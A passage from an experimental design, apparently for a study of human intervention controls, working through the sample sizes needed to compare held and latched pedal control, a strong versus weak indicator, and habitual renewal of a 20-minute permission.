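With 30 switches per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The experiment then needs about 2,210 switches per condition, which means 74 people. Different assumptions change this number considerably:

| Assumptions | People per condition |
|---|---|
| Error rates of 5% and 2.5%, 30 switches each, correlation of 0.05 | 74 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.10 | 118 |
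| The same as the first row, with 60 switches each | 60 |
| The same as the first row, with error rates of 1% and 0.5% | 381 |

Doubling the length of each session reduces the number of people needed per condition by only 14, because each further switch by the same person adds less information. A much lower error rate would make the experiment about five times as large, so a pilot study should estimate the rate first.

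Comparing held with latched control takes 148 people in all. The same 148 can also test the indicator if half of each pedal group gets the strong version and half gets the weak one, with 37 people in each combination. But 148 people are too few to show reliably whether the indicator helps more with one pedal than with the other. Detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points between those two benefits would take about four times as many, or nearly 600.

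At two and a half minutes per switch, a session would last 75 minutes. That is long enough to test the pedal, which is meant for brief interventions, but a 20-minute permission would expire only three times. To test whether people renew such a permission thoughtfully or by habit, researchers would have to follow them through weeks of ordinary work, as Faas and colleagues did with the tutors.
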